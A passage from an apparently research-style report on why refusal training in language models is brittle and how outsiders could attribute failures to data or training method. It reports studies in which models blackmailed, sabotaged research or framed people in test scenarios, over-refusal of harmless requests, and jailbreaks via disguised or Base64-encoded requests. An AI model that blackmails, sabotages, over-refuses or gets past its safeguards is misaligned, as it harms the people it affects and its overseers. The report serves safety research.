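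$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16. Methods that check only whether the first update avoids the sensitive directions would miss the problem.

Damage that grows with $t^4$ is the milder case at the start of training. If the first updates already pointed partly in a sensitive direction, the damage would grow with $t^2$, which is larger when $t$ is small. The result applies only early in training, while the weights remain close to their starting values. It fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that the differences were small at first and large later. It fits less well with Qi and colleagues' results on dialogue summaries, where most of the damage occurred in the first ten updates and hundreds more added little.

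The proof also assumes that the model already responds ideally on the safety behavior being studied, which isn't true of real models with brittle refusal, at least on disguised requests. Without this assumption, a small change in the weights could make refusal better as well as worse. Springer and colleagues call the assumption stronger than necessary and extend their main results to weaker local conditions. They still measure damage by the probability of the ideal responses, which can fall slightly because a model words its refusals differently, even if it gives no harmful answers.

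In the geometric theory, safety depends on sharply sensitive directions from the outset, but measurements of real models complicate this account. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that safety training made the relevant geometry flatter than in the baseline model, and that harmless fine-tuning then concentrated sensitivity in the later layers. Both could be right, since a flatter model can still have a few sensitive directions, but they suggest different places to intervene.

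The theorem doesn't establish the claim that better data can't fix the problem. The acceleration $\gamma$ depends on the new task and the starting model, so some datasets could do far more damage than others. The theorem also covers only training on the new task. If the data includes refusals that the model already gives, any movement away from them raises the loss, and gradient descent counteracts it. The 50 safety examples added to s1.1 probably worked this way.

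Nearly every experiment in this area used gradient descent, including those in which refusal survived, so gradient descent can't explain why some models lost much more refusal than others. The theory is more useful for explaining how harmless training can weaken refusal at all, and what a remedy should change.

One possible remedy is to make the original safety training less sensitive to later changes. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changes the RLHF objective to favor models whose safety reward stays high as their weights change. After further training on Alpaca's ordinary instructions, Mistral and Qwen models trained with the new objective kept more of their safety reward at the same KL divergence. The later training still used gradient descent on harmless data, so the difference came from the original safety training.

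## Developers' experiments on closed models

Developers of closed models can run comparisons that nobody else can, because they have the training data and the model's weights from every stage. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team used this access to find out which stage of training gives Gemini its safety behavior. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* attributes most of that behavior to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) combined, not to later stages such as reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic have published narrower experiments in which they replaced part of their safety training and kept the rest.

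### Gemini before and after its later training

The team took copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had completed only pretraining. It trained each with SFT on the Gemini mixture, the company's own collection of SFT examples. It then compared these SFT-only models with the released versions, which had also gone through the later stages.

To test refusal, the team measured how often a model responded unsafely to harmful requests and how often it refused harmless requests that looked harmful. In other tests, the models faced ethical dilemmas or had to speed up a program, and automated raters checked for bad choices or cheating. The team also ran automated raters on responses to 50,000 anonymized requests from users of Google's AI Studio, but warns that many of the flagged responses were probably false alarms.

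The SFT-only and released models got "remarkably similar" scores across the tests. The team had not expected this and now plans to try changing Gemini's behavior at the SFT stage. It does not extend the claim to other model families and notes that future versions of Gemini may differ.

The result suggests that Gemini's later training has little net effect on how often the model refuses. It is weaker evidence about which requests the model refuses, because two models that each answered 50 of 1,000 harmful requests could have answered the same 50 or entirely different ones. Google DeepMind also doesn't describe any test of adversarial robustness. Jailbreaks, supplied openings or further fine-tuning might still reveal differences between the SFT-only models and the released ones, much as Lu and colleagues' two OLMo versions refused at similar rates after SFT but differed after DPO.

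### Was the later training simply weak?

Google DeepMind published the result on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Among several objections, one reader suggested that Google's post-training team might be bad at safety RL, in which case the finding doesn't show what RL can do in general. A later training stage can also look weak because its data gives the model little to learn from, as in *Value Drifts*.

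RL has clearly changed safety-related behavior in other experiments. PPO nearly eliminated harmful answers on one of Janiak and colleagues' test sets. In OpenAI's experiment with synthetic documents about AI systems, scores on all but one of the conversation tests improved as reasoning RL continued, even though that training included no safety examples. Additional RL affected scores on those tests more than the documents did.

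The same reader thought the tests might miss the properties that RL affects. The ethical dilemmas came from Petri, an automated tool for auditing models, but the team had cut them down to single prompts, so they would not detect a change that appears only after many turns of conversation.

Another reader asked how the models scored before SFT, since the experiment doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and SFT. Base models rarely refuse, so SFT probably accounts for most of the refusal, but this is less clear for cheating or the ethical dilemmas. Someone else asked whether the team had used exactly the same data and settings as the SFT stage of the released models, since a difference could hide an effect of the later stages.

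The experiment also tested the stages in only one order, with SFT before safety RL. It shows that SFT is enough to roughly match the released models' scores, but safety RL applied directly to the pretrained models might have matched them too. In that case, SFT would appear responsible for the scores only because it came first.

### How the effects of a method can arrive as data

Even a perfect comparison of stages would not separate data from method, because every stage includes both. The difficulty is greatest when another model, the teacher, writes the SFT responses. Suppose a developer uses RL to teach one model to refuse disguised requests, saves its responses, and trains a new model on them with SFT. The new model might refuse disguised requests before it has had any RL. Someone comparing its stages would credit SFT, although the responses came from a teacher trained with RL. Shenfeld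 and colleagues' experiment with an RL-trained teacher showed that this kind of transfer can work.

One LessWrong reader asked whether "SFT" in the Gemini experiment included training on responses from earlier models that had been through RL. If it did, the experiment shows that a new model doesn't need to repeat the RL, but not that RL was unnecessary in the first place.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives a public example of a pipeline, used for the company's o-series reasoning models, in which SFT and RL rely on the same safety policy and reward model. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then placed the relevant safety policy in the system prompt and had a model write its reasoning and an answer that referred to the policy. A reward model with access to the policy scored these responses, and OpenAI kept the high-scoring ones. It then removed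 the policy from the prompts and used SFT to train the model to give the same responses without it. In the final RL stage, the same reward model scored the model's new responses.

The reward model influences training twice, first by selecting the SFT data and then by providing the reward during RL. If the selected responses already teach most of what the reward model favors, RL may add little. A test that stopped after SFT would make the reward model look unimportant, even though it had selected the SFT examples.

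OpenAI introduced this safety reward after o1-preview, the first model in the series. The next version, o1, resisted jailbreaks better but refused slightly more of XSTest's harmless questions. This fits the idea that the RL stage had an effect, but OpenAI also changed other parts of the training between the two releases, including its guidelines for how a model should respond.

### Swapping responses between two pipelines

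In a follow-up post, Google DeepMind came closer to isolating the data. The team wanted to know why removing bad examples from SFT data often fails to remove the behavior they show. It studied three traits that Gemini had after SFT and some other models lacked:

- **Date confusion:** the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarizes recent documents.
- **Blackmail:** the model threatens someone in a contrived scenario that gives it a motive and an opportunity.
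- **Negative emotion:** the model expresses distress after a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

The method compares two training pipelines that differ in their starting models, prompts and responses, then swaps one part at a time. The team chose Gemini 3 Flash, which showed the traits after SFT, and OLMo 3, an open model that did not. It drew 10,000 random prompts from OLMo's SFT data and kept them fixed. Each prompt already had a response from one of two other open models, and the team collected new responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. It then trained a separate copy of the pretraining-only Gemini 3 Flash on each set of responses and tested each copy.

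Date confusion and blackmail appeared when Gemini 3 Flash was trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not when it was trained on OLMo's. Only the responses had changed, so they were the main cause. The results with Kimi and GLM were similar, with students' scores moving in the direction of their teachers' scores. But the students scored lower than their teachers on date confusion and higher on blackmail.

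Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with OLMo's, and with those prompts the choice of teacher made little difference. The starting model also seemed to matter, because OLMo showed much less negative emotion than Gemini after training on the same OLMo data. So the responses, the prompts and pretraining each clearly affected at least one trait, and a result for one trait would have been a poor predictor of the others.

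The team then looked for the particular responses that carried each trait. About 7% of the prompts had a response that mentioned a date, and about 5% had one that involved role play. The team treated the first group as the likely source of date confusion and the second as the likely source of blackmail, and ran four versions of each experiment:

| Responses to the chosen prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Result |
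|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo's | The trait appeared |
| Prompts deleted | OLMo's | Little change from training on OLMo's responses alone |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | The trait disappeared |
| Prompts deleted | Gemini's | Little change from training on Gemini's responses alone |

Swapping 5% to 10% of the responses was enough to add or remove a trait, while deleting the same examples did almost nothing. A replacement response gives the model a direct example of different behavior. After a deletion, the model has no examples for those prompts and must generalize from the rest of the data. The remaining Gemini responses may contain milder versions of the trait, or may suggest the kind of assistant that would have it, but Google DeepMind couldn't tell which.

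The experiments ruled out one simple explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a teacher's traits from apparently unrelated text. This effect normally requires the two models to start from the same weights, but Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights and the traits still transferred.

Blackmail was also much easier to induce than date confusion. In one run, the team swapped in Gemini's responses for 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, where either Gemini or OLMo had refused. Blackmail increased even though these prompts made up less than 1% of the data. Nearly all the other swaps affected blackmail too, so this result is weak evidence of a special connection between refusal data and blackmail. Such experiments need a comparison with randomly chosen swaps of the same size.

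### Applying the method to refusal

The swapping experiments did not measure refusal, although some of the swapped responses were refusals. To study it the same way, a developer would need one pipeline that produces robust refusals and another that produces brittle ones. The developer would swap only the responses to harmful and borderline requests, keeping the starting model, the prompts and the SFT loss the same, and then test the resulting models for all four kinds of brittleness.

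If jailbreak success changed with the responses, their text would explain the difference between the two pipelines. If it stayed high with both sets, the cause could be the prompts, the starting model or the loss, and the developer would need to vary those too. Even a large effect of the responses would not rule out an effect of the training method. To check for one, the developer would also need to train on both sets with a second loss.

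Whether bad examples are deleted or replaced could be especially important here, because many kinds of brittleness are missing behaviors, such as failing to recover from a harmful opening. Replacing some responses can add examples of recovery that the data lacked, which deleting bad examples can't do.

Filtering seems to work better on refusal than on most other traits. In related experiments on a lightly trained version of OLMo 3 7B, researchers scored about 25,000 SFT examples for their influence on several behaviors, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and trained the model again. For most behaviors, this was no more effective than removing examples at random. Removing the examples that scored highest for refusal did reduce it, and adding such examples to a dataset of coding problems brought it back.

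A likely reason is that SFT had taught the model to refuse, whereas the starting model already had many of the other behaviors. OLMo is trained on instructions and reasoning in an intermediate stage before SFT, so it learns some assistant-like habits before it sees the data that the researchers filtered. The experiments showed that deleting examples can remove refusal, but they didn't show whether filtering can make the remaining refusals harder to break.

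### Replacing refusals with safe completions

OpenAI has tested a larger change to its safety training on a matched pair of models. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that refusal is brittle because training focuses on the user's apparent intent instead of the content of the response. In their example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a question about igniting a firework compound from a distance when it was phrased like an engineering problem, but refused when the user asked more bluntly for the same information.

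Their alternative trains the model to be as helpful as possible without giving a harmful response. The SFT examples show three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In RL, the reward for response $i$ is

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

where $h_i$ is helpfulness and $s_i$ is safety, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal. These invented scores show how the reward works for a question with both harmless and dangerous uses:

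| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| General answer with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General answer with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A model trained on this reward earns little for a stock refusal and loses reward for dangerous details anywhere in its response. In Young's terms, more of the response should affect expected harm, so training might act on later tokens too. Yuan and colleagues did not test this by supplying the opening of a response.

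For the matched experiment, the developers trained two models similar to o4-mini. The models had the same architecture, pretraining, amount of safety training and other post-training data, but one learned to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The developers tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each prompt.

The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale, because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of refusing outright. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the team thinks the additional failures were probably less severe.

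The paper also compares two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which used the old and new approaches. These models differed in architecture, data and general ability as well. People who didn't know which model had written each response judged both pairs on prompts about illegal activity:

| Human judgments | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Rated safe, matched models | 87% | 90% |
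| Rated safe, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful, matched models | 30% | 53% |
| Judged more helpful, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 32% | 56% |

The two comparisons mostly agree in these judgments but differ more in the automated tests. GPT-5 Thinking was 10 percentage points safer than o3 on malicious prompts, while the matched models were about equally safe. Safe-completion training alone therefore probably doesn't explain GPT-5's improvement on those prompts. Another change between the products may have caused it, or, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, the new training may work better on a more capable model.

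A test on 620 biology prompts showed a similar difference. The matched models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful, but GPT-5 Thinking was substantially safer than o3. Automated grading rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The matched experiment is good evidence that changing the safety training improved responses to ambiguous requests, but it doesn't separate data from method because the team changed both the SFT responses and the RL reward. The team also describes a new policy on illegal activity, which permits general information and forbids meaningful help with wrongdoing. If only the safe-completion model learned from that policy, the two models also differed in a third way. Training two more models, one with only the new SFT responses and one with only the new reward,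 would show how much each change contributed.

The new approach also makes phrase matching even less reliable, because a general answer can avoid giving harmful help without containing a refusal phrase.

### Teaching Claude with reasons

Anthropic has varied its training responses more finely, but in experiments on harmful actions rather than refusal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied scenarios where a model acting on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time on average.

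The team first used SFT on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model always declined to act harmfully, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added system prompt that asked the model to think about its ethical duties, and removed that prompt before training. The model still declined in every example, but it more often explained why the harmful action would be wrong. Training on the best version of these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

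The loss, the starting model and the kind of scenario stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the content of the responses mattered. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, because the team got similar results when it limited each dataset to 8,000. Longer responses might explain some of it. The result resembles Nguyen and colleagues' finding that responses with reasoning made refusals more robust on StrongREJECT, although Claude's reasons appeared in the visible response rather than in separate hidden reasoning.

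About 3 million tokens of a different dataset, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and Claude gave advice, worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. Claude had written a first response to each question and then revised it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. The rate of harmful actions was about 1% with the full process. Skipping the revision of responses raised it to 19%, while skipping a similar revision of the users' questions raised it only to 2%, so the quality of the responses mattered much more than that of the questions.

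Kutasov and colleagues used SFT for most of these comparisons because it was quicker, but they report similar effects when they used the same prompts in RL with suitable rewards. That suggests the benefit doesn't depend entirely on the SFT loss. They give no figures for a direct comparison, so it is unclear whether one method was better.

They also varied the data used in RL. The original training prompts contained harmful requests or jailbreak attempts, usually with little or no system prompt. The team added more varied system prompts and descriptions of software tools, but left the users' requests unchanged. Although the tools were never useful for the task, the model improved somewhat faster on the tests of harmful actions. A description of RL that gives only the algorithm and the reward would omit this change to the prompts.

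In Anthropic's experiments, unlike in the Gemini comparison, later RL continued to improve behavior. Anthropic trained four versions of a small Claude model differently, then gave them all the same harmlessness RL. The versions trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage, and even the baseline version improved. SFT and pretraining can therefore set a model's starting point while still allowing later RL to improve its behavior.

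The effects of Anthropic's training on synthetic documents lasted, whereas in OpenAI's experiment they mostly faded outside situations like those in the documents. Anthropic used different documents, including descriptions of Claude's values and stories about admirable AI systems. Its later RL also targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding and reasoning. Either difference could explain why the effects lasted only in Anthropic's case. Anthropic has separately reported that teaching models the content of their behavioral specification improves how they generalize from later alignment training.

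Comparisons of successive Claude models show larger improvements but are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials and that no model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so on the same evaluation. Anthropic changed its training data, RL environments and rewards between those models, so the drop can't be attributed to explanations alone.

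Some of the perfect scores may also reflect training on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but no other released models, on synthetic scenarios like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever used blackmail, but in situations unlike its training data it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Training on known jailbreaks could make refusal benchmark results similarly misleading, so a fall in attack success between two products is more convincing when the test includes attacks unlike those used in training.

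## What outsiders can learn about a closed training process

Google DeepMind could test Gemini at different stages of training because it had the checkpoints. Most people who study a closed model can only send it requests and read the responses. They can measure how brittle its refusals are, but they can't tell whether the data or the method caused the brittleness, because different training processes can produce the same model.

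### Two pipelines with the same result

Suppose two developers start from the same SFT model, which refuses a certain disguised request 10% of the time, and both train it further with RLHF. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the model can only refuse or comply and that training reaches the best solution to the RLHF objective. The log-odds of refusal then change by the gap between the two rewards, divided by the strength of the KL penalty:

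$$\log\frac{p_{\text{final}}}{1-p_{\text{final}}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{SFT}}}{1-p_{\text{SFT}}} + \frac{r_{\text{refuse}}-r_{\text{comply}}}{\beta}$$

The reward gap comes from the preference labels. If labelers prefer the refusal in a share $q$ of comparisons, a standard reward model learns a gap of $\log(q/(1-q))$. The first developer has careless labelers, who prefer the refusal 55.5% of the time, so the gap is about 0.22, and it sets $\beta$ to 0.1. The second has careful labelers, who prefer the refusal 90% of the time, so the gap is about 2.2, and it sets $\beta$ to 1. Training raises the log-odds of refusal by the gap divided by $\beta$, which is about 2.2 in both cases, so both refusal rates go from 10% to 50%.

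If the first developer's reward gaps are a tenth of the second's for every request, any given response has the same probability under both final models. No test of their outputs could tell the models apart, and even their weights could be identical. The next table adds the two combinations that neither developer tried.

| Refusal of the disguised request (invented) | Careless labels | Careful labels |
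|---|---|---|
| Strong KL penalty ($\beta = 1$) | 12% | 50% (second developer) |
| Weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) | 50% (first developer) | Almost 100% |

The first developer's model does worse than the best combination because of its data, and the second's does worse because of its method. An outsider who sees a refusal rate of 50% cannot tell which cell it came from. They could tell from the preference labels and the value of $\beta$, but not from the SFT checkpoint, because both developers started from the same one.

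Real training runs would rarely produce identical models, so a model's outputs can still contain clues about how it was trained. If a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Base64, its safety data may have lacked encoded requests. But training on the same data with a different loss might have led the model to refuse encoded requests too. Janiak and colleagues trained DPO and ORPO models on the same safety examples, and one generalized far better than the other.

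### When the model isn't what refuses

People who test a chatbot may not be testing the trained model. A separate classifier can block a request before the model reads it, or stop a response after the model has started writing. The company can also add a system prompt that calls for caution, or send suspicious requests to a different model. Each of these changes the refusal rate without changing the main model's training.

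Suppose a filter blocks 80% of harmful requests and the model refuses 75% of the rest. Attacks then succeed 5% of the time, the same rate as for an unfiltered model that refuses 95% of harmful requests. An outsider can't distinguish the two cases from the success rate alone, yet the two models would need very different repairs. Over-refusal is ambiguous in the same way, since an overcautious filter and an overcautious model can reject the same harmless question. A refusal in fixed wording may suggest a filter, but a filter can also pass the request to a fallback model, whose refusal can look like any other.

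When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Ordinary users can't ask for that. With an open model, researchers can at least remove the system prompt themselves, which is how Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2's prompt accounted for much of its over-refusal.

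### What each kind of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into several levels. Black-box access lets an auditor send requests and read responses. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune the model. The paper uses "outside-the-box" for information about how the developer built the model, including its training data, code, settings and internal test results.

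These levels cover most of what an investigation of refusal would need, but checkpoints and new training runs deserve separate rows.

| Access | What it reveals about data | What it reveals about method |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Kinds of request that the safety data may have missed | Very little |
| Token probabilities | How close the model is to complying with each kind of request | Whether training changed mainly the opening tokens, if the base model is also available |
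| Fine-tuning interface | Whether new examples repair a weakness | How easily further training removes refusal |
| Weights | Which requests the model represents as harmful | How the model computes refusal, but not which loss produced it |
| Checkpoints from each stage | Which stage changed refusal, but not whether its data was responsible | Which stage changed refusal, but not whether its method was responsible |
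| Training data and settings | What the examples covered and who wrote the responses | Which loss, reward and settings the developer used |
| New training runs | The effect of changing the data | The effect of changing the method |

Queries are the easiest form of access to obtain, but their results are the easiest to misread. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can change a model's behavior on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. This is a real risk with public benchmarks such as XSTest and StrongREJECT. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a later paper on AI auditing, argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and carries fewer risks than stronger access. Its reasoning is that responses from the actual system reflect how the system behaves in practice. This is a good argument for using queries to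 find out whether refusal fails, but finding out why it fails requires more access.

Outsiders could repeat Qi and colleagues' measurement of how deep refusal goes only if the developer gave them both token probabilities and access to the base model. Even then, they would learn only that refusal was shallow, not why, because Qi and colleagues explain shallow refusal one way under SFT and another under RLHF.

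Outsiders can run experiments through a fine-tuning interface, but only on a finished model. If 50 new safety examples repaired a weakness, they would know that data can fix it, but the original training method could still have caused it. The company running the interface may also protect the model without saying so, for example by mixing safety examples into each customer's data, as in Li and colleagues' tests.

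Access to the weights allows much stronger tests. Auditors can use the model's gradients to search for attacks, and can alter its internal activity to see what refusal depends on. But to infer how a model was trained from its internal structure, they would need to know what structure each training method produces. Nguyen and colleagues' SFT and ORPO models had similar refusal directions despite their different losses, so finding such a direction in an unfamiliar model would not identify the loss. Casper and colleagues' summary of auditing techniques lists evaluations of data and of methodology as impossible even with full white-box access, because both require outside-the-box information.

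With that information, auditors can look for likely causes, such as safety data that contained no role play or rejected responses that all came from one model. Casper and colleagues suggest helping auditors judge a particular repair by giving them the fine-tuning data and the weights from before and after. Comparing the two models comes close to an experiment, but the repair may have changed several things at once. Only new training runs can show what would have happened with the same method and different data. Researchers without access to a closed pipeline can run such experiments on open ones, such as OLMo, though the results may not carry over.

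### What developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities lead the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies each year on how much they publish about their main models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, and seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points. Part of the fall may come from a harder test, because the team made many indicators stricter and kept only nine unchanged. But the team also found cases where a company had stopped disclosing information it used to publish.

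Companies scored lowest on the information that would help most with attribution. They earned an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size and subjects. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of 34 points for information about the resources and methods behind their models. About half of the companies disclosed their training stages and the objective of each stage, a smaller share than in earlier editions. An outsider could learn from this disclosure that a model had been through SFT and then RL, but not which examples or settings either stage used.

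Eight companies listed the safety measures they applied in post-training, and three of them (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evaluations of how well they worked. None released the code and prompts needed to reproduce such an evaluation. Seven companies named the models that their own model was derived from, which can include a teacher that wrote its training responses. Knowing the teacher is useful because the effects of its own RL can pass to the new model through SFT data.

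None of the 100 indicators is specifically about preference data, reward models or ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of training). Preference labels could count as new human-generated data. Wan and colleagues ask about the main sources of that data and the instructions given to workers. A description of training objectives could mention a reward model. But a company could earn full marks without publishing any comparison between two versions of its safety training. The scores describe models current in May 2025, such as o3 and Claude 4.

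A developer can publish a model's weights without publishing how it was trained. DeepSeek and Alibaba released their models' weights and scored 32 and 26. Many of the experiments on refusal use Alibaba's Qwen models, so even researchers who work with open models often start from a model whose post-training they can't inspect.

The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary must cover all stages of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so preference data falls within its scope. Developers must also name any publicly released models that generated synthetic training data, and describe unreleased ones.

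The summary is still far too general to explain a refusal. Developers report the total amount of text across all sources in one of three very broad ranges, and don't have to reveal the mixture. A few thousand preference pairs would be undetectable among trillions of tokens of web text. Developers need to list private datasets from third parties only if these are publicly known. To protect trade secrets, the Commission also deliberately left out exactly how developers select data and train their models. The template covers general information, data sources and some aspects of data processing, but not reward models or ablations.

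These limits fit the summary's main purpose, which is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Compliance also began slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries as of 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The obligation had applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the obligation began have until August 2027.

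### Regulators and embedded evaluators

The Commission can now order corrections to an inadequate summary and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also allows it to request documents from developers and to evaluate models itself through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission could use these powers to learn much of what the public summary leaves out. But the powers are meant for checking compliance and investigating systemic risks, so the Commission would need such a reason to ask why a model's refusals are brittle, and the public might never see the answer.

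In September 2026, Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI soon promised the same. The first detailed arrangement involves METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026), six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

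None of those exclusions covers safety data or reward models, so METR may be able to study both. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR's proposed approach to incidents includes studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behavior, which is close to asking whether data or method caused a failure. But neither article mentions a right to order new training runs. Without new runs, METR would have to rely on existing records and any experiments Anthropic had already done.

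Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier.

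METR's earlier work shows both the value and the limits of such reviews. When METR (2025) reviewed a previous Anthropic risk report, Anthropic supplied all the non-public evidence, which consisted of existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. METR has still disagreed with the company publicly. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and wording of a staff survey.

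Evaluators' independence remains a concern, because the companies choose who reviews them. Anthropic will directly pay another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI's plans are less advanced. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors in October. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators who depend on interviews will learn less if staff are afraid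 to speak to them.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have commercial reasons to keep post-training private. A good set of preference data is expensive to collect, and a competitor who saw it could copy it or learn from its design. Wan and colleagues also say that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that disclosing risks could make a company easier to sue. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

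Developers also have a safety reason to keep training details private, and it is stronger for refusal than for most other behavior. Safety datasets often contain harmful answers, since preference methods need rejected responses. A full list of the disguises for harmful requests used in training would show attackers which ones the developer had missed. Publishing a reward model could let them search for harmful responses that it scores highly.

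These are good reasons not to publish everything, but developers could still give access to a small number of auditors. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. They could also use an interface that runs their tests on the model without letting them copy its weights. In one version, auditors develop a test on a mock model and mock data, then submit it for the developer to run on the real ones. Training experiments could work similarly, with the auditor specifying which examples to replace and the developer running the training.

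Contracts and professional rules can add protection, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors may pose less risk than employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. The technical protections are incomplete because some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct a model's weights, so developers need a way to object to particular requests. Deciding what to redact is harder, because the same detail can be both a valuable trade secret and the explanation for a failure.

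Companies also keep their training processes secret partly by choice. IBM earned every available point for disclosing the resources and methods behind its Granite model, including its training code. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than ordinary chatbot users do, so its example doesn't prove that OpenAI or Anthropic could be equally open without drawbacks.

### The smallest disclosure that would allow attribution

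A developer could start by publishing attack success and over-refusal rates for the checkpoint at the end of each training stage. This would take little effort and disclose almost nothing about the data, but outsiders could use it only to identify the stage at which refusal became brittle.

To separate the effects of data and method, the developer would need to publish the results of a two-by-two factorial experiment, with one model for each combination of original or new data and original or new method. It would already have the model trained on the original data with the original method, so it would need three more training runs from the same checkpoint, plus repeats with different random seeds.

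Along with the results, the developer would need to briefly describe what changed between the runs, such as the share of disguised requests, the source of the responses, the loss and the main settings. The developer could keep the requests, responses, labels and reward model private. An embedded evaluator could inspect them and confirm that nothing else differed between the runs and that the tests bypassed any filters or fallback models.

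Post-training usually costs much less than building a whole model. IBM told Wan and colleagues that it spent about $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, including $2 million on post-training and related experiments. The cost would be far higher for a leading model, but a developer could run the comparison on a smaller one, as OpenAI did when it compared refusal training with safe completions on models similar to o4-mini.
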